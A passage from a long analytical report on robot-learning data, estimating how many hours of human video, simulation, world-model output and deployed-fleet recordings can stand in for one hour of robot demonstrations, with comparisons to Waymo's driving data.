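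The main question is how many useful tasks depend on forces that a robot can't infer from vision and joint positions. A developer could test this by training two policies on the same glove recordings, one without the touch signals, and comparing them on tasks such as plugging in cables. If the performance gap shrank as the hours of recordings increased, Brooks's objection would matter less for a forecast about data quantity. If the gap stayed the same, developers would need to replace much of today's video.

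### The robot data that each recipe still uses

The recipes differ in where they use robot data. Some include it in general training, and others save it for the individual task.

| Study | Human video | Robot data in general training | Robot data for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 hours | 4 hours in the middle stage | 20 to 100 demonstrations, or one with matched human data |
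| DYNA-2 | 1,000,000 hours | None | Up to 10 hours |
| Xiang and colleagues | 5,100 hours | 250 hours | 50 to 200 demonstrations |
| *HumanScale* | 5,000 hours | None | 100 demonstrations |
| *ZimaBlue* | Up to 120,000 hours | About 6,000 hours | None |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, mixed version | 45,900 hours | 14,600 hours | None |

The two models that attempted new tasks without demonstrations had thousands of hours of robot data in their general training. Models trained with little or no robot data needed some for each task. For a general robot, these small amounts add up. If a home robot needs 10,000 skills, as assumed earlier, DYNA-2's recipe could take up to 100,000 hours of robot data. That is far less than pretraining on robot data seems to need, but about four times as much as all open robot datasets combined.

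### How many hours of video replace one robot hour?

No experiment has varied human video and robot data separately over a wide range and measured success on real robots. The available comparisons give very different estimates of how much human video it takes to replace a given amount of robot data.

In *HumanScale*, the error on familiar tasks fell from 0.0080 with 100 hours of video to 0.0067 with 5,000. If it fell linearly with the logarithm of the hours, about 1,500 hours of video would have matched the 5,000 hours of robot data, or 0.3 hours of video for each robot hour. On new tasks, even 100 hours of video did better than 5,000 hours of robot data. That would put the ratio below 0.02, which reflects the narrowness of the robot data more than the value of video.

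The mixed version of *Open-HumanWAM* allows an estimate, based on success rates, of how much human video can replace an hour of robot data. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised average success on 20 real tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, with no training on those tasks. AgiBot's policies gained between 13.5 and 21.6 points for each tenfold increase in robot data. At those rates, a gain of 10.5 points would have taken three to six times as much robot data, or about 30,000 to 73,000 extra hours. By this estimate, 0.6 to 1.5 hours of human video raised success as much as one extra hour of robot data would have.

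DYNA-2 suggests a higher rate of 7 to 13 hours of video for each robot hour. It scored 53% after a million hours of video, and extending AgiBot's results in a straight line gives the same score at about 80,000 to 140,000 hours of robot data. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because the tasks, robots and scoring were all different. DYNA-2 also had robot data for each task, which makes the video look more useful, but some of its tasks were probably harder, which makes the video look less useful.

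| Comparison | Hours of video per robot hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanScale*, familiar tasks | 0.3 | Measures prediction error only |
| *HumanScale*, new tasks | Less than 0.02 | Narrow robot data |
| *Open-HumanWAM*, 20 real tasks | 0.6 to 1.5 | Borrows AgiBot's rate of improvement |
| DYNA-2, 14 real tasks | 7 to 13 | Different tasks, robots and scoring |

A reasonable estimate is that, for pretraining, **one to ten hours of well-labelled, filtered first-person video can replace one hour of robot demonstrations**. The low end applies to varied video and to policies that mainly need to handle new places and objects. The high end applies to very large collections, where most of the footage adds little, and to tasks that depend on finger movements. The range doesn't apply to badly labelled video, which may not help at all, or to tasks that require a sense of touch.

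It also assumes that the developer still trains on some robot data. The policy learns how a particular robot's cameras and motors behave from the first few hours of data from that robot, and human video doesn't contain that information.

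## Replacing real recordings with simulation and generated video

Collecting data with wearable grippers and head cameras still requires a person to perform every task. A computer can instead generate recordings of a robot at work with a physics simulator, which calculates motion from equations, or a world model, which learns from video to predict what a camera will see after an action. Some policies trained only in simulation now move rigid objects better than policies trained on thousands of hours of real data. Tasks involving cloth, liquids or tightly fitting parts still mostly require real recordings.

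### How a simulator produces trajectories

A simulator stores the position and velocity of every joint and object. At each step it combines these with the motor command to calculate what happens next:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \phi)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the simulated world, $a_t$ the command, and $\phi$ the physical settings, such as mass and friction. The action label is exact because the software issued the command. A rendering program draws what the robot's cameras would see.

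A simulated robot still needs something to choose its commands. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a scripted planner. The planner places objects in one of more than 200,000 simulated indoor scenes from a collection called MolmoSpaces, picks a grasp, checks that the arm can reach it, and plans the motion. It retries after a failure, and the recordings include these retries so that the policy can learn to recover. This process generated 1.7 million trajectories.

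*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started from one human demonstration per task, performed with a simulated robot. For example, AI agents studied web images of mugs and wrote a program that produces mugs of many shapes, while other agents checked for errors such as detached handles. The agents then adapted the demonstration to each new mug. This process turned three demonstrations into more than 300 hours of data.

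### Why objects are harder than walking

Simulation works well for walking and flying because the robot can keep correcting small errors, and engineers can measure its weight and motors in advance. It works less well for handling objects, which depends on properties nobody has measured, and a small error can determine whether the robot succeeds.

A gripper that squeezes a 200-gram cup with a force $N$ from each side can hold it up if $2\mu N \geq mg$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $mg$ is the cup's weight. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, 2.2 newtons is enough. But if the real value is 0.4, the gripper needs 2.45 newtons, so a 2.2-newton squeeze lets the cup slip. Cloth is harder to simulate, because a towel can bend in countless ways that depend on its weave and thickness. Scientific American calls this mismatch between simulation and reality the reality gap, and says it is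 why a robot that can do parkour can't wash dishes.

*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem inside the simulator. The simulated humanoid often stopped slightly away from its target, which hardly matters for walking but can ruin a grasp. The software therefore moves the simulated furniture to fit where the robot actually stopped and reruns the attempt.

Domain randomisation is the usual way to narrow the reality gap. Engineers draw a new value of $\phi$ for each episode, rather than trying to find the one correct value, and change the scene's appearance too. *MolmoB0T* varied the lights, surface textures, friction, inertia, joint damping and camera positions. If the variation is wide enough, the real world resembles one more variant of the simulation. But randomisation can't supply an effect that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator models a towel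 as rigid, for example, the towel won't fold at any friction setting.

### Policies that never trained on real robot data

*MolmoB0T* tested its policies on 120 real pick-and-place attempts in four places. The best one, MolmoBot, succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. Most of this lead seems to come from MolmoBot's model design, although the paper attributes it to the simulated data. Another policy, trained on the same simulated data but with the design of the older π0, scored 46.5%. The better evidence for the simulated data is that this second policy clearly beat the original π0, which has the same design but learned from real recordings.

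Opening doors was harder. A specialist policy succeeded in 77.7% of attempts in simulation, but in only two of nine attempts on three real doors. Hardware faults affected the real trials, so the true gap may be smaller.

The team also found that more demonstrations improved picking, but adding more simulated environments made little difference when the number of demonstrations was fixed at 50,000. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that new places help more than extra demonstrations. It may be because MolmoBot's pretrained vision network could already handle unfamiliar rooms. Each real-world result also comes from only 30 attempts, too few to detect a modest gain.

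Dai and colleagues tested three two-armed tasks: putting a pot on a cooktop, hanging a mug on a rack, and putting a charger in a drawer. With 1,000 simulated trajectories per task, the average score on real robots was 57.6%, and with 16,000, the score was above 96% on every task. A policy trained on 4,000 simulated trajectories per task scored 30 points higher on average than one trained on 60 real demonstrations.

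In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra wrote programs that completed the tasks in simulation more than 95% of the time, but policies trained on the resulting recordings almost entirely failed on real robots. The programs paused, changed speed abruptly, and often moved the arm so that the wrist camera couldn't see the object. Keeping only successful simulated attempts is therefore not enough, because a successful attempt can still be a bad demonstration, as with folding T-shirts.

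After training on 800 simulated demonstrations and no real ones, Yang and colleagues' humanoid completed 66.7% of its attempts at three long tasks, 20 percentage points more than after training on 100 real demonstrations. But generating the simulated data was only 1.8 times as fast as recording data on a real robot, so complex simulation doesn't always save as much time as people expect.

Other results are much weaker. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) trained a policy on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task, and it succeeded 35% of the time on a real arm. It still did better than policies of a different design trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations.

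### The 89% and 12% figures

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives robot success rates of 89% and 12%, both from simulation. People often use these numbers to illustrate the reality gap, wrongly describing the 12% as the success rate in real homes.

The best result on RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as stacking items, is 89.4%, with 100 demonstrations for each task. BEHAVIOR-1K has long household chores in simulated homes, and the winning team in a 2025 competition on it fully completed 12.4% of tasks, or scored about 26% with partial credit.

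The mistake seems to have started with Stanford HAI's own summary page, *Technical Performance* (2026), which describes the 12% as success on "real household tasks". eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* then presented the figures under the heading "Great in the lab, lost in the living room". The contrast between the figures shows that long chores are much harder than short tasks, but it doesn't measure how much performance drops between a simulator and a real home.

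### Mixing simulated and real data

Developers don't have to choose between simulated and real data. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual objective for training on both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

Each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right is the policy's error in copying one kind of demonstration, and $\alpha$ is the probability that a training example comes from simulation. The choice of $\alpha$ matters because simulated examples can far outnumber real ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) tested a range of ratios because simply pooling the two datasets would have made only 1.6% of the examples real.

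*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that adding simulated data raised average success from 45.3% to 83.2% on six real tasks with two robots. Much of the gain came from closing a door, where success rose from 10% to 100%, but average success on the other five tasks also rose, from 52% to 80%.

Real data doesn't always add much to simulation, however. Yang and colleagues found that training on both real and simulated demonstrations worked no better than training on simulation alone. Their simulated scenes were detailed reconstructions of the real test site, so the real demonstrations probably had less to correct.

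### DreamDojo: a simulator learned from video

A world model learns from video how materials such as cloth and water move, so it doesn't need equations for them. Given the current images and an action, it generates the next images. A developer can give it a new sequence of robot commands and save the video it generates, with the commands as the action labels. Some systems reverse this order. According to the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), DreamGen first generates a video of a robot doing a task and then infers the actions from it.

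NVIDIA's *DreamDojo*, one of the best-documented examples, is a general video generator trained further on 44,711 hours of first-person video, nearly all of it crowdsourced. The video had no action labels, so *DreamDojo* used latent actions, which are short codes for what changed between frames. The model learned to predict the next frames from the current frame and these codes.

The developers then replaced the part of the network that reads the codes with one that reads a particular robot's commands, and trained the model on a small set of recordings from that robot. Finally, they trained a faster version that generates each image in 4 steps instead of 35. It produces 10.8 frames a second on one processor, which is roughly real time. A thousand such processors running nonstop could generate about 9 million hours a year, more than the 0.6 million to 5 million usable hours that China's training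 sites can record, so the supply of generated hours is not the problem.

Human video improved the predictions, but not by much. On two sets of robot recordings with unfamiliar objects and actions, pretraining on matching human video with latent actions reduced squared pixel error by about 7% to 9%. Pretraining without any action codes helped slightly on one set and not at all on the other. When human judges compared generated videos, they preferred the physics in those from the smaller DreamDojo model 62.5% of the time over the physics in those from the same generator without the human video.

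Adding more hours of video seems to have helped surprisingly little. On a test set built to resemble the crowdsourced video, 55 hours of laboratory video accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement in pixel accuracy. Adding 829 hours from another collection accounted for most of the rest, and the 43,827 crowdsourced hours accounted for only about 4%. These training runs were shorter than the final one, so they may understate the value of the large collection. Pixel accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a grasp succeeds.

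The developers demonstrated three uses for DreamDojo. It predicted how well different versions of a fruit-packing policy would perform, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.995 with real results. It helped a robot choose between possible actions by predicting their outcomes. It also let an operator steer a virtual robot in real time, which might eventually allow teleoperation without a physical robot. But the developers did not train a policy on generated episodes, so DreamDojo provides no direct evidence that its output can replace robot data.

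### When the generated future is wrong

The predicted success rates in the fruit-packing test were often too high, and the developers acknowledge that the model has trouble generating subtle failures. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by giving seven world models the starting images and recorded actions from real episodes, then comparing the generated video with what actually happened. In one case, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit but the generated one picked it up.

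DreamDojo scored 50.6 out of 100 over the first 30 seconds and 27.1 over full episodes of about two minutes. A world model predicts later images from its own earlier ones, so its errors accumulate. The best model, GE-Sim 2.0, fell only from 73.9 to 63.3, though it had already trained on a similar robot. Over full episodes, it scored 73.5 for putting the arm and objects in the right places but 60.3 for the right physical outcome. For example, a generated video can show the arm moving correctly but the towel it is holding moving incorrectly.

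Such errors matter less for testing policies than for training them. If a world model wrongly shows an action succeeding, a policy trained on that result learns to repeat an action that fails in reality. A developer choosing between policies mainly needs the right ranking, and occasional errors can average out. *WoVR+* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in a world model and on a real robot, across six combinations of policy and task. Conventional simulators can also rank policies. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five policies on matching simulated and real layouts and found the same order in both.

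### Training on generated episodes

The results of training on generated video vary widely. *BWM* (2026) compares policies trained on 25 generated trajectories for each of two tasks. Average success ranged from 14% to 94.5% across world models, compared with 71.5% for a policy trained on the benchmark's "real" data. Duan and colleagues note that this benchmark tests its policies in a simulator, so the 94.5% isn't evidence of success on a physical robot.

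Some good evidence also comes from physical robots. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that fine-tuning a policy on generated data worked almost as well as fine-tuning on real data, and that using both raised success by 11% over real data alone. In *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026), two policy designs trained on a handful of real demonstrations succeeded 8.6% and 14.3% of the time. With 50 generated trajectories added per task, they performed at least as well as policies trained on 50 real ones.

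The gains can be much smaller when objects' starting positions vary. *WoVR+* trained a world model on 500 real attempts, then combined the successful episodes it generated with the successful real ones. Further training the policy on this mixture raised its success rate from 71% to 91% when objects always started in the same places, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% when their starting positions varied. Because the mixture included real episodes, even the larger gain isn't due to generated video alone.

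The choice of world model also matters on real robots. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) used two world models to improve policies on four real tasks. The model designed to follow actions more closely improved the policies on all four tasks, while the other brought no improvement or made them worse on two. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) replaced half of the real demonstrations with generated ones. These closely resembled real episodes, but their usefulness still depended on the policy and the task.

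### Does a world model create information?

In one sense, it can't. Let $W$ be the facts about the world that a policy needs, $D$ everything that went into the world model, including its starting images, and $G$ the generated episodes. If $G$ depends on the world only through $D$, information theory gives

$$I(W;G) \leq I(W;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A million generated towel folds can't reveal how a fabric behaves if nothing in the training data did. Wang, Chou and colleagues, in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, warn users of their demonstration that the cloth will look strange if they push the robot's arms somewhere the training data never went.

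But a policy can't use all the information in $D$ directly. Human video, for example, shows how thousands of objects move but contains no robot commands. A world model can learn from both this video and a small amount of robot data, then produce examples in the form a policy needs. This resembles rephrasing text for language models, which can make existing knowledge easier to learn.

New information has to come from outside the model that generates the data. Checking generated episodes against reality adds some, and so does recording what happens when a real robot acts. *WorldSample* (2026) records a robot's real attempts and continually updates its world model with them, while the model generates variations on those attempts.

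Physics simulators can supplement scarce recordings in a way that world models mostly can't, because a simulator's equations contain knowledge that no robot had to record. World models trained on human video are largely another way of using that video, so a forecast shouldn't count the same hours twice.

### What simulation can supply

Several of these experiments compare simulated and real demonstrations directly. The simulated demonstrations gave better results each time, so the ratio of simulated to real demonstrations in each experiment is an upper limit on how many simulated ones are needed to replace a real one.

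| Comparison | Simulated | Real | Simulated demonstrations per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, humanoid | 800 | 100 | Less than 8 |
| *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer*, one arm | about 800 per task | 50 per task | Less than 16, with different model designs |
| Dai and colleagues, two arms | 4,000 per task | 60 per task | Less than 67 |

*MolmoB0T* suggests a lower ratio for pretraining. Its 1.7 million simulated trajectories total about 9,400 hours, assuming 20 seconds each, and they produced a better pick-and-place policy than π0, which was trained on more than 10,000 real hours. For this skill, a simulated hour would then be worth at least as much as a real one, though the real data also covered many other skills.

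A reasonable estimate is that **one to ten hours of good simulated data can replace one hour of robot demonstrations** for picking up, moving and placing rigid objects, and for simple drawers and doors, though the evidence for doors is thin. Simulation can also supply most of the practice for walking and flying. For other skills, it can supply a wide variety of shapes, lighting and camera positions.

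A cautious forecast should not yet count on simulation for cloth, food, liquids, tight plugs or anything that depends on delicate force. *MolmoB0T* leaves out soft objects and contact-rich tasks because they are hard to simulate accurately. These include the zips and power strips that AgiBot's policy never mastered with 30,000 hours of data, so simulation is weakest where more data would be especially useful.

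World models may help with these skills once there are enough real recordings of them. The experiments on physical robots suggest that adding generated episodes can have the same effect as multiplying the real data for a task by one to two, and occasionally more. A factor of one means no gain, which is realistic if the world model is poor or the task is unlike the videos the model was trained on.

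## Letting working robots collect the data

A robot that folds towels in a hotel laundry can record data from its cameras and motors all day while the hotel pays for the folding. If the recordings improve the policy, the robot can take on more work, which justifies deploying more robots that record more data. Engineers call this loop a data flywheel. It is hard to start because nobody will deploy a robot until it is useful, and the robot may need the data to become useful.

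At current rates, a fleet of about 6,000 to 50,000 robots in varied jobs would produce more useful data than all the large paid collection efforts combined. Far fewer robots seem to be doing such work today.

### Starting with ordinary engineering

Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, proposes starting the flywheel with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. A company picks a job in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change. Its engineers divide the job into modules, such as planning the arm's path and controlling its motors, and test each one separately. They combine these modules with learned models to make a robot reliable enough to sell. The robot records data as it works, which the company uses to develop related skills.

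Goldberg expects single networks that learn the whole job to work best eventually. The proposal is a way to get enough data in the meantime, without waiting the 100,000 years suggested by the comparison with text.

Ambi Robotics follows this plan with machines that sort parcels. They drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out, which is acceptable in a warehouse because a dropped parcel usually does little harm. Over four years the machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of data, or about seven seconds per package. Most industrial robots don't provide comparable data. Goldberg notes that factories save little of their data, partly because jobs such as welding hardly vary.

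### Does parcel data help with anything else?

*PRIME-1* (Satish, Mahler and Goldberg) describes a model that Ambi pretrained on 20 million images from its machines. The model learned to reconstruct one camera's view from another's. Ambi then adapted it to judge depth from two cameras and to predict where suction cups would hold a parcel. Its errors on these two tasks were 19% and 16% lower than those of Ambi's previous models.

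The depth error kept falling as the team added data, but they used only about a tenth of their collection, citing cost and compute. A shortage of data was therefore not what limited this model.

Both tests involved handling parcels, and the pretraining used images without motor commands, so the results provide little evidence about whether 22 years of picking up parcels would help a robot fold a towel. When the team pretrained on public images from other settings instead of Ambi's own, the depth error was 23% higher. This suggests that data from one setting transfers imperfectly to another, though the public collections may also have been smaller. Ambi has used the model as a basis for a parcel-stacking machine but hasn't published a measurement of how much the sorting data helped.

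An experiment with π0.7 gives better evidence about the value of varied data. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the fifth of their data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The version without the varied fifth did significantly worse on short tasks they had collected no data for. Repetitive recordings may still help a robot do its existing job, but a company that wants a general robot has to keep moving it into new jobs.

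### Learning from success and failure

There are two ways for a policy to learn from its own attempts without copying its mistakes. It can train on human corrections, as in the clothes-folding experiment by Xu and colleagues. It can also train on scores for the robot's actions and learn to prefer the better ones, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a model from Physical Intelligence, combine the two. After each attempt, a person marks it as a success or a failure. The robot's reward at each time step is

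$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. A fast success therefore scores better than a slow one, and any failure scores badly. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the remaining reward from what the robot currently observes. The advantage of the robot's next $N$ steps is

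$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. Suppose the value function predicts that a towel fold will take another 500 steps. If it predicts 400 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 400 + 500 = 50, so the robot made faster progress than expected. If the towel slips and the prediction rises to 600, the advantage is −150.

The policy trains on all the attempts, each with a text label that marks the advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is working, its instructions include the positive label, which steers it towards the actions that worked better.

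The team improved the policy in rounds, retraining it after each batch of attempts. The table shows the results after two rounds.

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 without human help | 50% more successes per hour, with over 90% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without help and 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes per hour, with about 90% success at folding and labelling |
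| Folding one shirt with the collar up | 600 without help | 97% success |

The robot more than doubled its successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate at making espresso and folding a wider range of laundry. It also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight.

These gains took little data. With each attempt limited to 200 seconds, both rounds of T-shirt attempts took at most 33 robot-hours. Box assembly, with a 10-minute limit, took at most 320. But the policy had already been pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so the experiment shows how practice can make a capable robot more reliable, not how it can replace pretraining.

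The training method also mattered. Two other reinforcement learning methods, given the same T-shirt recordings, struggled to improve on the starting policy. People also had to judge the attempts, reset the scenes and make the corrections. A working fleet needs fewer manual resets, because the next towel arrives as part of the job, but it still needs a way to tell, without much human effort, whether the last one was folded properly.

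### Sharing experience between robots

For the flywheel to produce a general robot, experience from each job has to improve a shared model. Ai and colleagues tested part of this by training π0.7 on recordings of earlier policies, including the specialists' practice. They labelled recordings by speed, quality and whether the robot had made a mistake. Without further training on individual tasks, π0.7 matched the specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It finished more work per hour than they did at building boxes and folding varied laundry.

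A version trained without the robots' own attempts did worse on all of these tasks. Without the labels, adding lower-quality laundry demonstrations could make the policy worse. The experiment is good evidence that one model can learn from several specialists' experience, but it doesn't test whether practice at making espresso helps with laundry.

π0.7's T-shirt test shows how well a skill can carry over to a different robot. Most of the model's laundry data came from small two-armed robots, and none came from the larger, heavier industrial arms used in the test. The model succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience but had never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%.

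Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suited those arms better. If this kind of transfer between robots is common, a fleet's recordings will keep some of their value when the company replaces its robots. Still, success was often above 90% on familiar tasks but only 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

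AgiBot has been testing ways to pool experience across a fleet of robots. *SOP* (2026) introduced the company's system for training one policy on several tasks while a group of robots performs them. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared their attempts and human corrections on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The resulting policy averaged 95% success, with the largest gains on tasks that took three to five minutes.

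AgiBot has since extended reinforcement learning to about a hundred robots, as 董 reports. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers 96 robots and five tasks: arranging flowers, folding clothes, charging phones, assembling stools and packaging phones. The team also tested its policies on two robots of the same model that had contributed no data, with 120 attempts per policy on each task. Even robots of the same model differ slightly in hardware and calibration. Adapting to these differences is easier than adapting to a new kind of robot, but a fleet would be of little use if its robots couldn't learn from each other.

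### What happened with driving

Self-driving cars offer the longest record of a data flywheel for machines that act in the physical world. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It announced its first million miles without a human driver in *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). By the end of June 2026, the total was 271.3 million miles. Waymo reported this year that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, which is a million in less than two days.

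Data was only one reason for the slow start. The project began before modern deep learning, and its early system relied on many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians. Robot companies today start with much better models.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, studied how much more data and compute would improve Waymo's driving models. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and no autonomous driving. They trained 84 models to predict how the car and other road users would move. The error fell roughly as a power law in training compute, $C$, and the best way to spend a larger budget was

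$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.44}$$

where $N_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of parameters and $D_{\text{opt}}$ the number of training examples. Ten times as much compute therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples. Larger training budgets also led to fewer failures in simulated driving, where a failure meant causing a collision or making much more or less progress than the human driver.

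The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same compute, so they needed far more data for their size. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to train on a lot of it to cover the unusual cases. The error also began to level off at the largest compute budgets, and the researchers list the limited dataset as one likely reason.

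So data may have limited the models in that study, but Waymo itself now has plenty of data on ordinary driving. Its fleet covers the study's 5.6 million miles in about ten days. Data on serious crashes is much harder to collect. Human drivers on comparable roads have about one crash involving serious injury every 4.8 million miles, so at that rate the study's entire dataset would contain about one.

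Waymo fills this gap with simulation. Waymo (2026) describes billions of simulated miles and a world model that can, for example, continue a real drive with a vehicle coming the wrong way. More data doesn't solve every problem. Waymo (2026) argues from its first 200 million driverless miles that cameras alone aren't enough for safe driving.

Proving that the cars are safe also takes a lot of driving. If a fleet has had no serious crashes, the distance $m$, in millions of miles, needed to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate is

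$$e^{-0.21m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 14$$

Waymo now drives that much in about three and a half weeks, but it was out of reach when the company had driven only a million miles. Waymo's current figures show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. The company did the analysis itself, but used crash reports that US regulators require.

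Rare events and validation have therefore probably held Waymo back more in recent years than a shortage of ordinary driving data. Many robot jobs should be easier to start with, because mistakes such as a badly folded towel don't hurt anyone. A robot that cooks or lifts people would face much the same problem as a self-driving car.

The driving study also suggests that deployed robots could collect data by recording the people around them. Waymo's cars record nearby drivers, and ten miles of this observed driving improved predictions as much as two or three miles recorded by the car's own driver. This may overstate the value of observed driving, because all of it came from the same cars' sensors. A robot in a restaurant kitchen could similarly record the cooks.

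### Thirty million hours a year

If 10,000 robots worked ten hours a day for 300 days a year, they would record

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 300 = 30\ \text{million hours}$$

or 3,000 hours each. Waymo shows that recording on this scale is feasible. At the 12.5 miles an hour averaged in the driving study, 4 million miles a week would be about 17 million hours a year.

But 3,000 hours per robot may be optimistic. Ambi's fleet recorded its 22 years' worth of data at an average of about 48,000 hours a year. Even if the fleet averaged only 40 machines, half of the 80 it eventually deployed, each would have recorded just 1,200 hours a year.

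Most of the hours would also be repetitive, and as a robot gets better at a fixed job, it makes fewer of the mistakes it could learn from. AgiBot's 99.99% success rate on its electronics line, for example, implies only six or seven failures in nearly 65,000 operations.

A large fleet would still find many failures. At one attempt a minute, 10,000 robots would make 1.8 billion attempts a year, and even a 0.01% failure rate would give 180,000 failures. 董 reports that Ma Yecheng, Dyna Robotics' chief scientist, especially values recordings in which a robot makes a mistake, recovers and finishes the job. Dyna uses a reward model to spot abnormal situations, then collects more examples of how to recover from them.

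Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly describes a system that learns continuously from the fleet. One part, the critic, flags poor driving for further training. Selecting data this way makes a fleet's recordings more useful and lets a developer avoid training on all 30 million hours.

No experiment has measured how many hours of ordinary robot work equal one hour of varied demonstrations in pretraining. Ten hours seems plausible for a fleet spread across many jobs and buildings, and 100 for a fleet that repeats a few factory tasks. Both figures are guesses, and they affect the result more than the number of hours each robot works.

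### Who owns the recordings?

Waymo runs its own fleet, so it can use what the cars record. A robot maker that sells its machines may need each customer's permission, and a factory may not want to share video of its production methods. The data could therefore end up split among many owners. If ten companies had 1,000 robots each, none would collect as much data for improving its robots as a single company with 10,000.

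*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced another arrangement, a Physical Intelligence service that lets companies upload their data, adapt its latest models and run them on their own robots. The company says it learns how to improve the models from how people use them. Most of the robots featured in the announcement get their commands from models running on remote servers, so recording their experience would be technically easy. Whether Physical Intelligence can train on those recordings depends on its agreements with customers.

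### How many robots would be enough?

Robots are no longer especially scarce. AgiBot had built 15,000 by the end of June 2026, up from 5,000 in 2025, according to a Shanghai official at the forum that 董 covered. But some of these robots may be dancing at events, recording demonstrations at training sites or sitting in warehouses.

Real deployments are much smaller. In August 2025, an auto-parts maker bought nearly 100 AgiBot robots for a factory. *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) called this China's first large-scale commercial deployment of such robots. Revenue is also limited. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Physical Intelligence had no revenue as of October, though its rival Skild AI says its sales have passed an annual rate of $100 million. Perhaps a thousand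 general-purpose robots do useful paid work every day, but there is no reliable count.

The table compares deployment with the main paid sources of data, using the collection rates and substitution rates estimated earlier. Each working robot is assumed to record 3,000 hours a year, with ten of those hours worth one hour of demonstrations, so each robot contributes the equivalent of 300 hours of demonstrations a year.

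| Paid source | Hours a year | Equivalent hours of robot demonstrations | Working robots needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation at China's training sites | 0.6 to 5 million | 0.6 to 5 million | 2,000 to 17,000 |
| First-person video from JD.com and Maxinsights | about 10 million | 1 to 10 million | 3,300 to 33,000 |
| Gripper data from Generalist AI | about 0.5 million | 0.2 to 0.5 million | 700 to 1,700 |
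| Total | about 11 to 16 million | 1.8 to 15.5 million | 6,000 to 52,000 |

Working robots would therefore overtake paid collection as a data source once there were roughly **6,000 to 50,000 of them in varied jobs**. If the robots only repeated a few factory tasks, it would take about 60,000 to 500,000. The total for paid collection leaves out smaller suppliers, and paid collection is growing, so the threshold will probably rise.

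A single company could get there much sooner. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in a year. About 330 robots in varied jobs would match that, if those hours are as good as robot demonstrations. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* used a similar amount of gripper data, which the same number of robots could match in a year or less.

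The data could also help pay for the robots. At the market price of 500 to 1,000 yuan per hour of teleoperation, 300 equivalent hours a year would be worth 150,000 to 300,000 yuan. Leju's humanoids sell for about 308,000 yuan on average, so a developer might be willing to place robots with customers at a loss to get the recordings. This only works if the robots do the job well enough that customers keep using them.

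## Checking the argument against games and general-purpose models

Video games avoid most of the problems that make robot data scarce. Players post vast amounts of footage for free. A developer can run many copies of a game at once, restart them instantly and often score an attempt from the text on the screen. If only a shortage of recordings held robot policies back, game-playing policies should be far ahead. They are ahead, but the best ones only roughly match a novice in a few unfamiliar games. General-purpose language models complicate the comparison because they now solve new puzzle games and operate simulated robots with little or no training on gameplay or robot recordings.

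### Recovering key presses from video

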